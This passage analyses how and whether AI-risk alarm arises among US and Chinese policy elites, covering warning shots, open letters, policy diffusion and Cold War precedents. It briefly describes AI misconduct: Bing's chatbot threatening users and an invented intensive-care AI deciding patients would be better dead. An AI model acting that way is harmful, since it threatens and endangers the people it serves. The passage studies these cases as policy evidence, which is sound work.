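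The historical evidence for this route is thinner than it first appears. Guest had the impression that films about nuclear war contributed to the 1986 Reykjavík summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, and that *Armageddon* contributed to a NASA programme to track asteroids, but said that the post's historical claims were unchecked. The nuclear example has some support, since Reagan saw *The Day After* before its broadcast in 1983 and wrote in his diary that it was very depressing. But the summit came three years later, and Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons long before the film. The asteroid example is weaker, because a committee of the House of Representatives asked NASA for a plan to find large asteroids in 1994, around the time that fragments of a comet struck Jupiter and four years before *Armageddon* opened in 1998.

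Open letters work differently, by showing who is worried. They resemble a cascade in which everybody speaks at once, so no signatory has to go first. The letter that called for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 had 1,404 signatories when Guest wrote about it in 2023, many of whom were not computer science academics. By comparison, ICML, a single machine-learning conference, had 30,000 attendees in 2021. Guest didn't know what the academics who signed had believed a year earlier. The letter may have changed few researchers' minds but still mattered to officials, by showing them that respected scientists would put their names to such a demand.

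### Who is receptive

Some groups are easier to alarm than others. Guest suggests this depends on how open a group is to ideas that sound weird and how closely its members follow AI. The kind of incident may also matter, since some people might react more to harm in the physical world than to harm that stays online.

Some of these factors can make officials more worried about a danger while others make the same officials less worried. Military planners, for example, follow new weapons closely and prepare for unlikely disasters as part of their job. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* suggests that they might be shaken by a demonstration in which one drone running AI-written software beats ten drones running the best earlier software, even if the public hardly noticed. But they would also want the software, and people who depend on a system every day have a reason to hope that its faults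 are minor. The post reports that an estimated 80,000 US personnel use the Maven Smart System, which applies AI to military data, and that adding language models made it five times faster at targeting.

Policy elites' general beliefs about technology also affect how receptive they are to warnings. Guest describes a worldview in which technical progress is nearly always good and regulation is nearly always bad. Someone who holds it may hear every warning about AI as another familiar complaint. Arguing that AI is an exception would probably persuade them more than listing more harms.

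### Why alarming events often change nothing

In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Elmore argues that people must already understand a danger to recognise an event as a warning about it. Elmore therefore rejects the expectation, held by many people in AI safety, that a small disaster will persuade others of the danger.

Elmore illustrates the point with an imagined case in which an AI running intensive-care equipment decides that costs and suffering would be lowest if the patients were dead. Several thousand people die. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a bad software update, and a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most of the public has settled on an explanation or lost interest. Some people then debate whether the patients should have been kept alive at all. The next time AI is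 suspected of killing people, the public worries less because it has heard the story before.

The case is invented and combines several misfortunes, but the causes of real disasters are often disputed too. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* points out that scientists still haven't settled the origin of COVID-19 or of the 1918 flu. Showing that AI helped somebody design a virus would be even harder. The company that ran the model might have deleted the conversations or want to hide them, and a careful attacker could split the work among several accounts and models. When a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, it was unclear at first whether AI had contributed.

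Even when everyone agrees that an AI system was responsible, they may not learn why it acted as it did. Investigators of the *Exxon Valdez* grounding identified an overworked third mate, a captain impaired by alcohol and a company that had not provided a rested crew, and each finding suggested a rule. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that AI companies can't produce a comparable account when a model misbehaves, because engineers train models and don't design their inner workings. The companies instead retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. The incident then seems to be over, and officials have no finding on which to base a law.

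Party politics can make people reject a warning before they have examined it. Once one party's leaders adopt a cause, members of the other party find it harder to support. Attitudes to vaccines in the United States divided further along party lines during COVID-19, even though the virus threatened both parties' voters. AI policy is vulnerable to the same problem, as Trump's immediate cancellation of Biden's executive order suggests. Policy elites are more likely to take a warning seriously if it comes from both parties, or from people with no obvious party.

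A near miss may even reassure people. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted in a comment under Elmore's post, wrote that people found the threats funny because it obviously couldn't carry them out. Users made memes about it, and Microsoft patched the behaviour. Gwern explains that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People can see the same chatbot as a machine that makes threats and will one day be capable of more, or as a machine with a harmless bug. Since a warning shot by definition does limited damage, people can always interpret it the second way.

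People also get used to dangers that grow gradually. According to *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, police use of drones to drop tear gas caused regional outrage in 2018 and 2024 but no lasting response. Ukrainian robots have since captured positions without infantry, and newspapers report this as defence industry news. Anyone shown such an attack in 2015 would probably have been shocked. AI models also improve gradually, with each release only somewhat better than the one before. Rachit Dubey, who studies how people perceive climate change, has found that presentation can counteract some of this. People saw a bigger change when a chart showed whether a lake had frozen each winter than when it showed a gradually rising temperature. The equivalent for AI might be a list of tasks that models can do now but could not do last year.

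The amount of damage also doesn't reliably predict the reaction. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security community. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, hit only its billing systems, but the company stopped the pipeline as a precaution. Drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved. Even enormous harm may not be enough. COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, yet governments have done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic.

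*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* argues that an event has to be unexpected to change anyone's beliefs, and that cyberattacks on infrastructure may not do so because experts have predicted them for so long. If so, following Elmore's advice to educate officials in advance would make the eventual event less shocking, and so less likely to change their minds. But an event that comes as a complete surprise is open to any explanation, including the company's. The two positions are compatible if officials know roughly what to look for but don't expect to see it so soon, or on such a scale. Elmore, for example, already understood AI risk but still felt a jolt on first seeing ChatGPT hold a conversation.

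### Raising the alarm on purpose

Since waiting for events is unreliable, some people try to bring about a risk-awareness moment or make it come sooner. They brief legislators, publish books, organise letters and hold protests. Guest thought it was uncertain and "very contested" whether this does more good than harm.

The main argument for making officials aware of the risk early is that it gains time. Laws and agreements take years, and the events most likely to frighten officials, such as a large accident or an obviously powerful system, may come only when AI is already close to being able to cause a much larger catastrophe. If officials become worried two years before such an event, they have two more years to draft rules and build the means of enforcing them. And if AI improves suddenly, there may be no frightening event before it's too late. This argument applies only to measures that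 need a risk-awareness moment. Officials can justify some useful steps, such as better security at AI companies, by concerns they already have.

The most serious argument against raising the alarm is that it may speed AI up. To convince people that AI is dangerous, campaigners have to convince them that it is powerful, and some listeners will remember only that it is powerful. Reckless developers may join in. A government may start a crash project, and Guest notes that raising awareness early would then have been pointless, because it would have shortened the time it was supposed to gain. The atomic bomb is a precedent. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might be able to build one, and the letter helped start the American effort that built one first.

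One reply is that developers and governments no longer need campaigners to tell them that AI is powerful. By 2026, everyone who might start a large AI project had heard of the technology, so the argument about hype had less force than in early 2023. The reply works less well against the argument about crash projects, because a government that knows AI is powerful may not yet treat it as an emergency, so warnings could still prompt one. Much depends on what the warning is about. A warning that a rival may get AI first gives officials a reason to hurry, while a warning that nobody, including their own side, knows how to control it gives them a reason to slow down, provided that they believe it applies to their own laboratories.

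Campaigns can also damage a field's credibility. Guest understood that some people working on AI governance thought the *Slaughterbots* campaign had done this, particularly in the US government, where some officials found it sensationalist. This is a second-hand impression in a note, so it is weak evidence. The commenter on *Warning shots*, however, picked the same film as a model of good communication. Both views could be right, since a film that moves the public may irritate an official who knows how military drones work. Campaigners who want that official's trust may do better with a technical demonstration.

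False alarms could make later warnings harder to deliver. *The Lemoine Effect*, a page from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who announced in 2022 that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. According to the page, the most easily alarmed person always raises an alarm about AI too early. Others rightly dismiss it, and the issue is then hard to raise again, even once the technology has improved enough to justify alarm. The page claims that this happens to "all alarms", which is surely too strong. People warned about AI catastrophe for many years while systems were weak, and concern has still grown, fastest in 2026, according to *Warning shots*. The effect seems most likely when someone warns that something is already true and anyone can see that it isn't. Campaigners can reduce this risk by saying which future ability would worry them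 and why, so that a year without incidents doesn't prove them wrong.

Some people object to the alarm because they think the risk is tiny. One commenter on Elmore's post puts the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at about one in ten million, and expects the public to overreact to AI, just as deaths caused by self-driving cars bother people more than deaths caused by human drivers. On those numbers, a global pause would do far more harm than good, and so would frightening officials into one. Someone who puts the risk at one in ten will reach the opposite conclusion from the same facts about politics. Better evidence on how officials react won't settle that disagreement, because it is about how dangerous AI is.

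Another commenter doubts that accidents matter mainly for the political will they create. In aviation, that will already exists, and a crash is useful because investigators can study it and prevent the next one. The commenter would rather find and fix AI's problems at a small scale than pause until researchers have made the technology safe. This approach works well for failures that are small, visible and repeatable, but it protects much less against a catastrophic first failure, the kind that people who raise the alarm have in mind.

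Elmore's alternative to waiting for a disaster is slow, public campaigning through petitions, newspaper articles, volunteers and many one-to-one conversations, by people willing to look weird to their friends. Guest was more cautious and favoured helping technical experts, particularly in the United States and China, reach an informed consensus on the danger of AI systems pursuing goals their makers didn't intend. That has risks too, since the discussions could spread knowledge of how to build powerful systems or draw attention to their value. But it would improve the advice officials get in private, and a minister who asks three scientists about an alarming event would be more likely to hear the same answer from all of them.

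## The forecast that China would follow the United States within a year

Guest was about 70 percent confident that if US policy elites had a risk-awareness moment, Chinese policy elites would have one within a year.

The number comes from a footnote in Guest's 2023 report on agreements between countries. Unlike the report's estimate of how long an agreement would take to negotiate, it is a personal judgement and is not based on a model or past cases. The report's argument does not depend much on the forecast. Guest thought that alarm in one country might be enough for an agreement, because that country could offer the other something for joining, and that both would probably become alarmed anyway. The forecast matters more to people who plan to persuade Washington first and hope that Beijing will follow.

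Guest gives two reasons for the forecast. The events that alarm people, such as accidents or influential publications, are often visible in many countries. People who see another country acting very cautiously about AI may also take the danger more seriously themselves. If both are true, elite views in the United States and China should shift at similar times.

### Whether the same event reaches both countries

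The launch of ChatGPT is the best example so far of an event that both countries noticed. A few prominent Chinese scientists had begun discussing extreme risks from AI around 2020, and that discussion grew quickly in the first half of 2023, according to *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024). That June, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence held a full day of talks on the safety of frontier models, with leading scientists from China and the West. An American company's product launch had been enough to change the discussion in Beijing, although nobody had died or lost any money.

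Western writing about AI risk also reaches China. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026), by a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, draws on more than 60 mainland Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays on advanced AI. All four essays seemed to be freely available in China. The two most popular, *AI 2027* and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, probably had more than a million readers. About 85 percent of the Chinese pieces summarised the essays without taking a side. Guest suggested and supervised the project, so it isn't an independent check on Guest's forecast. It also measures what technology journalists publish, which may differ from what officials read. State-affiliated bodies took little part in the coverage. One state media outlet covered two of the essays, and a state-backed think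 tank discussed a third.

Chinese censorship could keep such warnings from reaching readers, and the study did find omissions. Only 43 percent of the pieces mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. One financial news service translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. The fellow suspects that writers and editors made most of these cuts themselves. They removed mentions of the rivalry but kept the warnings about AI's dangers, which may have made those warnings easier for Chinese readers to accept. News of an accident that embarrassed the party would probably be censored more heavily, though senior officials would hear about it anyway.

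Secrecy is a bigger problem for the forecast than censorship. If a classified test of an unreleased American model frightened the president, Chinese officials might learn only that Washington was worried, or not even that. If American officials instead became worried gradually, through private briefings, there would also be no single event for both countries to react to. In either case, the forecast would depend entirely on China learning from American caution.

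The two elites may also draw different conclusions from the same event. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay arguing that the AI industry had to slow itself down. He also asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He warned that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). Two days later, China's foreign ministry dismissed the American discussion as "fear-mongering". American readers could treat the chip controls as a side issue, but Chinese officials were unlikely to.

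### Whether caution is convincing

Some events of 2023 look like Chinese elites learning about AI risk from the West. In October, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan co-wrote a paper with the Western computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warning that unchecked AI could lead to human extinction. The same month, Xi Jinping introduced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for AI to remain under human control. According to Sheehan, Chinese scientists have more influence on policy than American ones do, so it is plausible that Western scientists' concerns reached Chinese leaders through them.

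But the idea had reached Chinese policy earlier. In September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology asked for AI to stay "always under human control". That year Gao Wen, a computer scientist who has led a Politburo study session on AI, co-wrote a paper on AI that improves itself until it far surpasses people. The paper argued that without enough countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Gao may have learned from Western researchers, who had made similar arguments before, but he can't have learned from alarm in the American government, because there was hardly any in 2021. This history shows that ideas about AI risk spread between scientists over several years, but not that fear among American officials would spread to Chinese officials within one year.

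How much a government should learn from its rival's caution depends on what else could explain that caution. Suppose a Chinese adviser thinks there is a 20 percent chance that frontier models are close to escaping control. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Washington then orders its own leading company to stop a training run. The adviser thinks Washington would be 60 percent likely to do this if the danger were real, and only 10 percent likely otherwise, because the order hurts an American company. By Bayes' rule, the adviser's estimate should rise to

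(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%.

Suppose Washington only proposes that both countries slow down. The adviser thinks there is an 80 percent chance Washington would do this if the danger were real, and a 60 percent chance even if it weren't, because a joint slowdown would preserve the American lead. The adviser's estimate that the danger is real then rises only from 20 percent to 25 percent. An adviser who suspects a trick can therefore be rational and still learn little from the proposal.

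This is close to how Chinese officials and state media responded in September 2026. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that the calls for a slowdown were seen in China as an attempt to keep the American lead. Qi (2026), in the Global Times article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quoted experts who thought that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. The Global Times is a party newspaper and chooses its experts accordingly, so the article is better evidence of the official line than of what advisers believe. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that people in Chinese technology and policy circles, much like their American counterparts, were sceptical of a slowdown but didn't reject it outright.

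However, the episode only partly tests Guest's forecast, because the caution came mainly from company executives. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown too, and wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. Chinese officials therefore had no caution from the American government to learn from.

Leaders may also hide their concern to avoid spurring a rival, an exception Guest mentions. China has less to learn from if American leaders do this. The forecast could also come true without anyone outside China knowing, because Chinese leaders might hide their own concern. Official talks could let a government tell its rival privately about concern it hides in public.

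Even officials who accept that AI is dangerous may refuse to slow it down. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, Gao Wen said that "development is paramount" and opposed restrictions that would hold AI back because of "one concern or another", according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). Five years earlier, Gao had put his name to the argument that uncontrolled AI would end in catastrophe. He already understood the risk, and the Americans' concern did not persuade him to support a slowdown.

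### Whether the timing would match

China's reaction to ChatGPT gives a rough idea of how quickly its officials might respond to a shared event. Xi's initiative came about 11 months after the release. In July 2024, 20 months after the release, the party's leaders called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" in the document from their Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for about five years. Only the first response would have fallen within Guest's one-year limit, and neither was an extreme measure. Officials might respond faster to a frightening accident than they did to a chatbot.

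The two elites may also start from different levels of concern, so an event that raises concern equally in both could push only one past the threshold. Guest acknowledged that cultural or bureaucratic factors could produce different responses to the same event, but did not say how much these factors lowered the estimate.

The forecast also leaves unclear whether a Chinese moment that comes before the American one would count. Read literally, "within a year" seems to mean the year afterwards. But if the aim is an agreement, the important thing is that both elites are alarmed at the same time, so a Chinese moment that began earlier and hasn't ended should count.

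### What research on policy diffusion predicts

Political scientists have studied how policies pass from one government to another, mostly in areas such as taxation, trade and public health. In the *Introduction* to a set of articles on the spread of markets and democracy, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) define diffusion as a process in which earlier choices in other countries systematically affect a government's own choices. Diffusion in this sense differs somewhat from the spread of alarm. The definition covers a government that copies another's safety law without fearing AI, but it excludes two governments that react separately to the same accident. The research is still useful because it distinguishes four ways one country can influence another, which lead to different predictions about rivals.

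Learning, the mechanism Guest had in mind, occurs when officials change their beliefs because another country's choices give them new evidence. But most studies of learning look at policies whose results other governments can measure, such as growth after a country sells off state companies. If the United States banned a dangerous training run and no disaster followed, China would see no success to copy. It could learn only from the Americans' willingness to accept the ban's drawbacks. Governments also learn selectively. One article in the collection found that rich countries paid attention to evidence in favour of shrinking the public sector and heavily discounted evidence against it. Chinese officials who regard falling behind as the greatest danger might be just as selective with evidence about AI.

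Emulation means copying what respected countries or experts regard as proper, even without evidence that it works. It often produces commitments on paper. Simmons and colleagues cite a study which found that many countries ratified international treaties on welfare rights, but only the developed ones went on to spend more. If China's AI policy followed this pattern, we would expect China to adopt the vocabulary of safety and set up a safety institute before it limited any company. Countries tend to copy those they feel close to, and the United States and China feel little kinship. Their scientists feel more, which may explain why joint statements by scientists have come more easily than joint rules.

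Competition pushes countries to match policies that give their rivals an advantage. In the standard example, one country relaxes its strict regulations and others follow because they fear losing investment and jobs. This pressure is strongest between close competitors, such as the United States and China. It should spread haste more easily than caution, because if Washington slows its companies, Beijing has a chance to catch up. A cautious policy would spread through competition only if it brought some advantage, for instance if foreign customers preferred models that had passed a strict safety test.

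The last mechanism is coercion, in which a stronger country changes a weaker one's incentives through force, money or control of information. American chip controls are coercive, but they aim to limit what China can build. They could slow Chinese AI without making Chinese officials more afraid of it. Pressure or payment might therefore get China to accept an agreement, but it wouldn't cause a risk-awareness moment there.

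All four mechanisms can operate at once. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden found evidence of each in the antismoking policies of the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000, though imitation of larger cities had a shorter-lived effect than the other three. But those cities shared a language and a national government, and they did not fear that banning smoking in restaurants would leave them vulnerable to one another. Between two hostile powers, competition is probably the strongest of the four, and it makes Guest's forecast less likely to come true.

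### What 70 percent leaves open

Even if China became alarmed within a year of the United States, the alarm might not have spread from one country to the other. Braun and Gilardi (2006) point out that a series of countries adopting the same policy can look like diffusion even when each government decided on its own. *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, by Volden, Ting and Carpenter, compares a model in which governments learn only from their own experience with one in which they also learn from each other. The results were similar enough that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting independently. Gilardi (2016) likewise distinguishes diffusion, which is a process, from policies becoming more alike, which is an outcome, and Guest's 70 percent is a forecast of an outcome.

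Two sets of purely illustrative numbers show how much this matters. In the first, a shared event has a 50 percent chance of causing a Chinese moment within the year, learning from American caution has a 30 percent chance, and domestic causes have a 15 percent chance. If these causes are independent, China avoids a moment only when all three fail, so the chance of a moment is

1 − (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.85) ≈ 70%.

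In the second, domestic causes have a 60 percent chance of producing a moment, and every kind of spread together has a 25 percent chance:

1 − (0.4 × 0.75) = 70%.

A forecaster would report a 70 percent chance of a Chinese moment in both cases. Without the American moment and the event behind it, that chance would fall to 15 percent in the first case but only to 60 percent in the second, so spread adds 55 percentage points in the first and 10 in the second. A campaigner who believed the first set of numbers would have good reason to concentrate on Washington, while one who believed the second would do better to find out what was worrying people in Beijing.

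On the first set of numbers, the chance of a Chinese moment also depends on what causes the American one. If private briefings alarm Washington and no public event occurs, only learning and domestic causes remain, and the chance drops to 1 − (0.7 × 0.85), or about 40 percent. If American leaders also hide their alarm, it drops to 15 percent, because only domestic causes are left. On the second set of numbers, the chance can't fall below 60 percent, whatever happens in Washington.

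The causes would not be independent. Chinese officials who distrust American companies may dismiss both an accident that those companies report and the caution that follows it. Suppose there is an even chance that Beijing is receptive. If it is, the shared event has an 80 percent chance of producing a Chinese moment and learning has a 50 percent chance. If it isn't, the chances are 20 and 10 percent. The averages are still 50 and 30 percent, as in the first set, but the overall chance of a Chinese moment falls from 70 to about 65 percent. The drop is small, but it means that additional routes for alarm to spread raise the overall chance by less when the same distrust can block all of them.

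A more informative forecast would also give the chance that China has a moment in the same year if the United States doesn't. The difference between the two probabilities would still overstate how much these moments spread if something else, such as rapid technical progress, were worrying both governments separately. Researchers could check for this by looking at whether Chinese agencies had begun drafting their measures before the American moment, and whether their internal documents refer to it.

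### The Bristol estimates

The Bristol AI Safety Centre's follow-up to Guest's work, also from 2023, is a possible starting point for that second number because it estimated each country separately. Its forecaster put the chance that a moment was already under way among US policy elites at 44 percent. For China, the summary gives 54 percent and the main text 57 percent, with no explanation for the difference. If no moment had happened yet, the forecaster put the chance of one by 2026 at 60 percent. The reasoning for that figure is mostly about the United States.

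The forecaster reached these numbers by listing considerations on each side and weighting them in Guesstimate, an online tool for calculating with uncertain quantities. The American list included public warnings by Hinton and others and growing concern among senators. The forecaster weighed these against doubts about extinction and the lack of political will for drastic measures. The Chinese list included speeches at the United Nations by a diplomat and by the adviser Yi Zeng, existing rules on algorithms, and the ease with which an authoritarian government can regulate. The forecaster weighed these against China's wish to catch up and the lack of specific concern about catastrophe. The weights were the forecaster's own judgement, so the calculation organised the reasoning without adding evidence.

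If the 60 percent applies to the United States and to the case where no moment had come by 2023, the two American figures imply a chance of 0.44 + (0.56 × 0.6), or about 78 percent, that one would come by 2026. Guest's forecast could be right with very little spread between the countries if Chinese moments that came before the American one count. If China's 54 percent is right and is independent of what happens in the United States, China is more likely than not to have already had its own moment when the American one arrives. If it hasn't, it needs only a 35 percent chance of having one in the following year, from any cause, to bring the total to Guest's 70 percent, because 1 − (0.46 × 0.65) ≈ 70%.

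The Bristol figures for 2023 were probably too high. Much of the evidence for them is speeches and testimony, which show attention to AI risk more than willingness to make large sacrifices. Guest, who gave the forecaster feedback, thought in 2023 that neither country's policy elites had yet had a risk-awareness moment. The American retreat from AI safety in 2025 fits Guest's view better than the Bristol figures, although a moment could have come and gone. If the starting figure for China is lower, a forecast of 70 percent depends more on a moment spreading there from the United States.

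### If China moved first

Guest gave no figure for the chance that the United States would follow China. China has sometimes been ahead on policy. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (July 2023), Sheehan described Beijing as leading the way with rules for algorithms and chatbots, and looked for lessons for other regulators. In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer suggests that Western governments treat China as a live experiment in spreading AI quickly through an economy. Both concern learning from China's policies, which other governments can do without sharing its fears about AI.

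There is one clear case of fear spreading from China to the United States. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, people in American technology and defence circles noticed immediately and began to worry about losing a race. The plan changed how influential Americans thought about AI, but it made them afraid of China rather than of AI itself. When Chinese leaders warned about the dangers of AI in 2025, Washington continued to move away from safety.

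A Chinese government that restrained its own companies might have more effect. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes a common argument in AI safety discussions that America must slow down before it builds something that escapes human control, but can't do so unless China does, and China won't. If Beijing stopped a training run at one of its leading companies, people could no longer assume that China won't slow down. American officials who were already worried would find it easier to propose limits at home.

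Others in Washington would see a Chinese pause as an opportunity. When a reporter asked in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down or face tighter rules, Trump replied that the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way (Chen 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). A president with that aim might use the pause to extend the lead. American officials could also suspect a trick, as Chinese officials did, because a country that is behind gains time if everyone slows down. Chinese leaders debate in private, so Washington might not learn how frightened they were. An American risk-awareness moment therefore seems less likely to follow a Chinese one within a year than the reverse, unless Beijing makes a sacrifice that outsiders can see.

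## Whether alarm crossed borders over nuclear weapons, reactors and the ozone layer

Nuclear weapons, reactor accidents and the ozone hole each frightened powerful people in more than one country, so they offer a rough test of whether alarm spreads between rivals. Commentators already use them as precedents for AI. In May 2026, Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* compared the Cuban Missile Crisis and Chernobyl to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose ability to find and exploit software flaws had alarmed governments. Guest also thought the missile crisis had contributed to a risk-awareness moment, but had not checked the history. The historical record gives less support to the idea that alarm spreads than these comparisons suggest.

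### The Cuban Missile Crisis

In October 1962 the United States obtained photographs of nuclear missile sites that the Soviet Union was building in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly ordered the removal of the missiles. Leaders in Washington and Moscow faced the same danger at the same time, so alarm didn't have to spread from one capital to the other.

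Two agreements followed within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Kennedy, Khrushchev and their advisers had struggled throughout the crisis to understand each other's intentions, according to the Office of the Historian's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, a US State Department history. To prevent a repeat, the two governments agreed on 20 June 1963, just under eight months after the crisis ended, to set up a direct communications link, the "hotline". HISTORY.com's *United States and Soviet Union agree to establish a nuclear "hot line"* (2009) calls this "a small step". On 5 August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

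Talks on a test ban had begun in 1958, after years of public worry about fallout, so MyHistorian's *Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* overstates the link when it calls the treaty "a direct consequence" of the Cuban missile crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union had also both proposed a hotline before the crisis, but the Soviet Union wanted it only as part of a treaty on complete disarmament, according to EBSCO's reference article on the subject. After the crisis, the Soviet Union accepted the hotline without that condition. This change of position is better evidence that fear mattered than the test ban treaty is.

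The treaty was also easier to accept than a full ban. It still allowed underground tests, so each country could check the other's compliance without sending inspectors (The Daily Item, *JFK's arms control treaty still major milestone*, 2013). Both countries went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

A secret trade, as well as fear, helped end the Cuban missile crisis. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) describes how Kennedy's brother Robert met the Soviet ambassador on the evening of 27 October and secretly agreed that the United States would remove its own missiles from Turkey in return, which it did the following April. For years, anyone who knew only the public story would have overestimated how much the Soviet Union had conceded out of fear, because that story left out part of what it had gained.

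China and France refused to sign the test ban. China's leaders knew how close the superpowers had come to war, but they kept working on their own bomb and first tested it in October 1964. More than 100 other countries signed the treaty, but the countries that negotiated it were the two superpowers, which had been through the crisis together, and Britain, an American ally.

### The nuclear fears of 1983

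The events of 1983 are harder to interpret because historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. NATO was about to deploy new American missiles in Europe that could reach western Russia in less than ten minutes. In early November NATO held Able Archer 83, a yearly exercise in which its headquarters practised moving from conventional to nuclear war. In the most dramatic account, Soviet leaders wrongly believed the exercise was cover for a real attack and prepared to strike first.

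The National Security Archive (2018), a research institute in Washington, has published Soviet documents that support part of this account. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its officers that their main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. The resulting intelligence programme was called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Eight days after Able Archer ended, the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, warned in *Pravda* that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from a real deployment. A confidential military journal repeated the warning in February 1984, which suggests the warning was more than propaganda.

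*The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) uses archives from across the former Warsaw Pact to argue that Soviet leaders never expected an attack that November. Their intelligence services had watched similar exercises for years and knew the script in advance. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war. Some Soviet-bloc forces went on alert, but only until 9 November, the day the exercise moved to nuclear use. The Politburo's next two meetings were mainly about domestic matters. Miles also traces most of the evidence for a near-war to one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain.

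Some of the disagreement is over how to read the same quotations. In July 1981 Andropov told the head of East Germany's secret police that the United States was preparing for war but not willing to start one. Miles quotes this as evidence that Andropov thought the Americans understood the risks. The National Security Archive includes what he said next, "Maybe I am wrong." General Viktor Yesin, who served in the Soviet missile forces, recalled knowing that NATO was only holding an exercise, but added that nobody could completely rule out a strike.

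Miles is more convincing about November, because leaders who expected an attack would hardly have stood their forces down on the most dangerous day. But Soviet leaders could fear an accidental war without expecting an attack that week, and Miles accepts that Andropov feared one. In June 1983 Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, told Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador, that war could come through miscalculation. He said that both countries' leaders should share an awareness of this danger, and that he did not see it in the Reagan administration.

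Ronald Reagan's intelligence agencies mostly told him that the Soviet fear wasn't genuine. Records collected by the National Security Archive (2013) show that CIA analysts concluded in December 1983 that Moscow was exaggerating the danger of war, partly to stop the new missiles. A formal estimate in May 1984 found that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. The next month the CIA's director, William Casey, questioned this in a memo. He argued that bluster is easy, but the Soviet armed forces were accepting real disruption, such as delaying troop rotations and no longer helping with the harvest. The estimate's main drafters wrote to him a day later and suggested that he play down his memo.

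In 1990, after more than 75 interviews, a presidential advisory board reached a conclusion closer to Casey's. According to the National Security Archive (2025), the board found that the assessments given to Reagan had understated the risk. The agencies had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders knew, as Americans did, that the United States would not start a nuclear war.

Reagan seems to have reached a similar view much earlier. In a *Diary Entry* (1983) for 18 November, a week after the exercise, he described the Soviets as "so paranoid about being attacked" that Americans ought to tell them nobody intended it. In June 1984 he wrote that "maybe they are scared of us" and that he wanted to discuss it with them face to face. But his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, recalled in 1988 that Reagan had thought the fear was either paranoia or a trick, and that the United States could ignore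 it in both cases. The diary deserves more weight because Reagan wrote it at the time.

It is still unclear what changed Reagan's mind, or how much it changed. The November entry doesn't mention Able Archer. On the same day he attended a briefing on the American plan for nuclear war, which he called "a most sobering experience". In January 1984 he gave a speech that was noticeably more conciliatory towards Moscow. Enck (2021) studied Reagan's diary and other records, and believed that Able Archer had influenced this more conciliatory policy, but also found that Reagan had wanted peace with the Soviets as early as 1981.

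*The Day After*, the television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. Reagan found it depressing, but in his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October he concluded that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent". By 18 November he was calling the film "anti-nuke" propaganda. His secretary of state, George Shultz, was due to appear on television straight after it to argue that it showed why the government should continue its existing policy. About 100 million Americans watched the broadcast, but there is little sign that it influenced Soviet leaders. Miles notes that the East German leader, Erich Honecker, mentioned the film to visiting members of Congress in 1986, but this does not show that he learned anything from it.

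The spread of nuclear winter research to Moscow is easier to trace. In 1982 and 1983 Western scientists warned that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cool the Earth's surface. Soviet researchers also modelled the effect, but they used worst-case Western assumptions about smoke, so their results were not the independent confirmation that Soviet spokesmen claimed. In 1984 the CIA investigated what Soviet leaders thought of the hypothesis and how much they were using it for propaganda.

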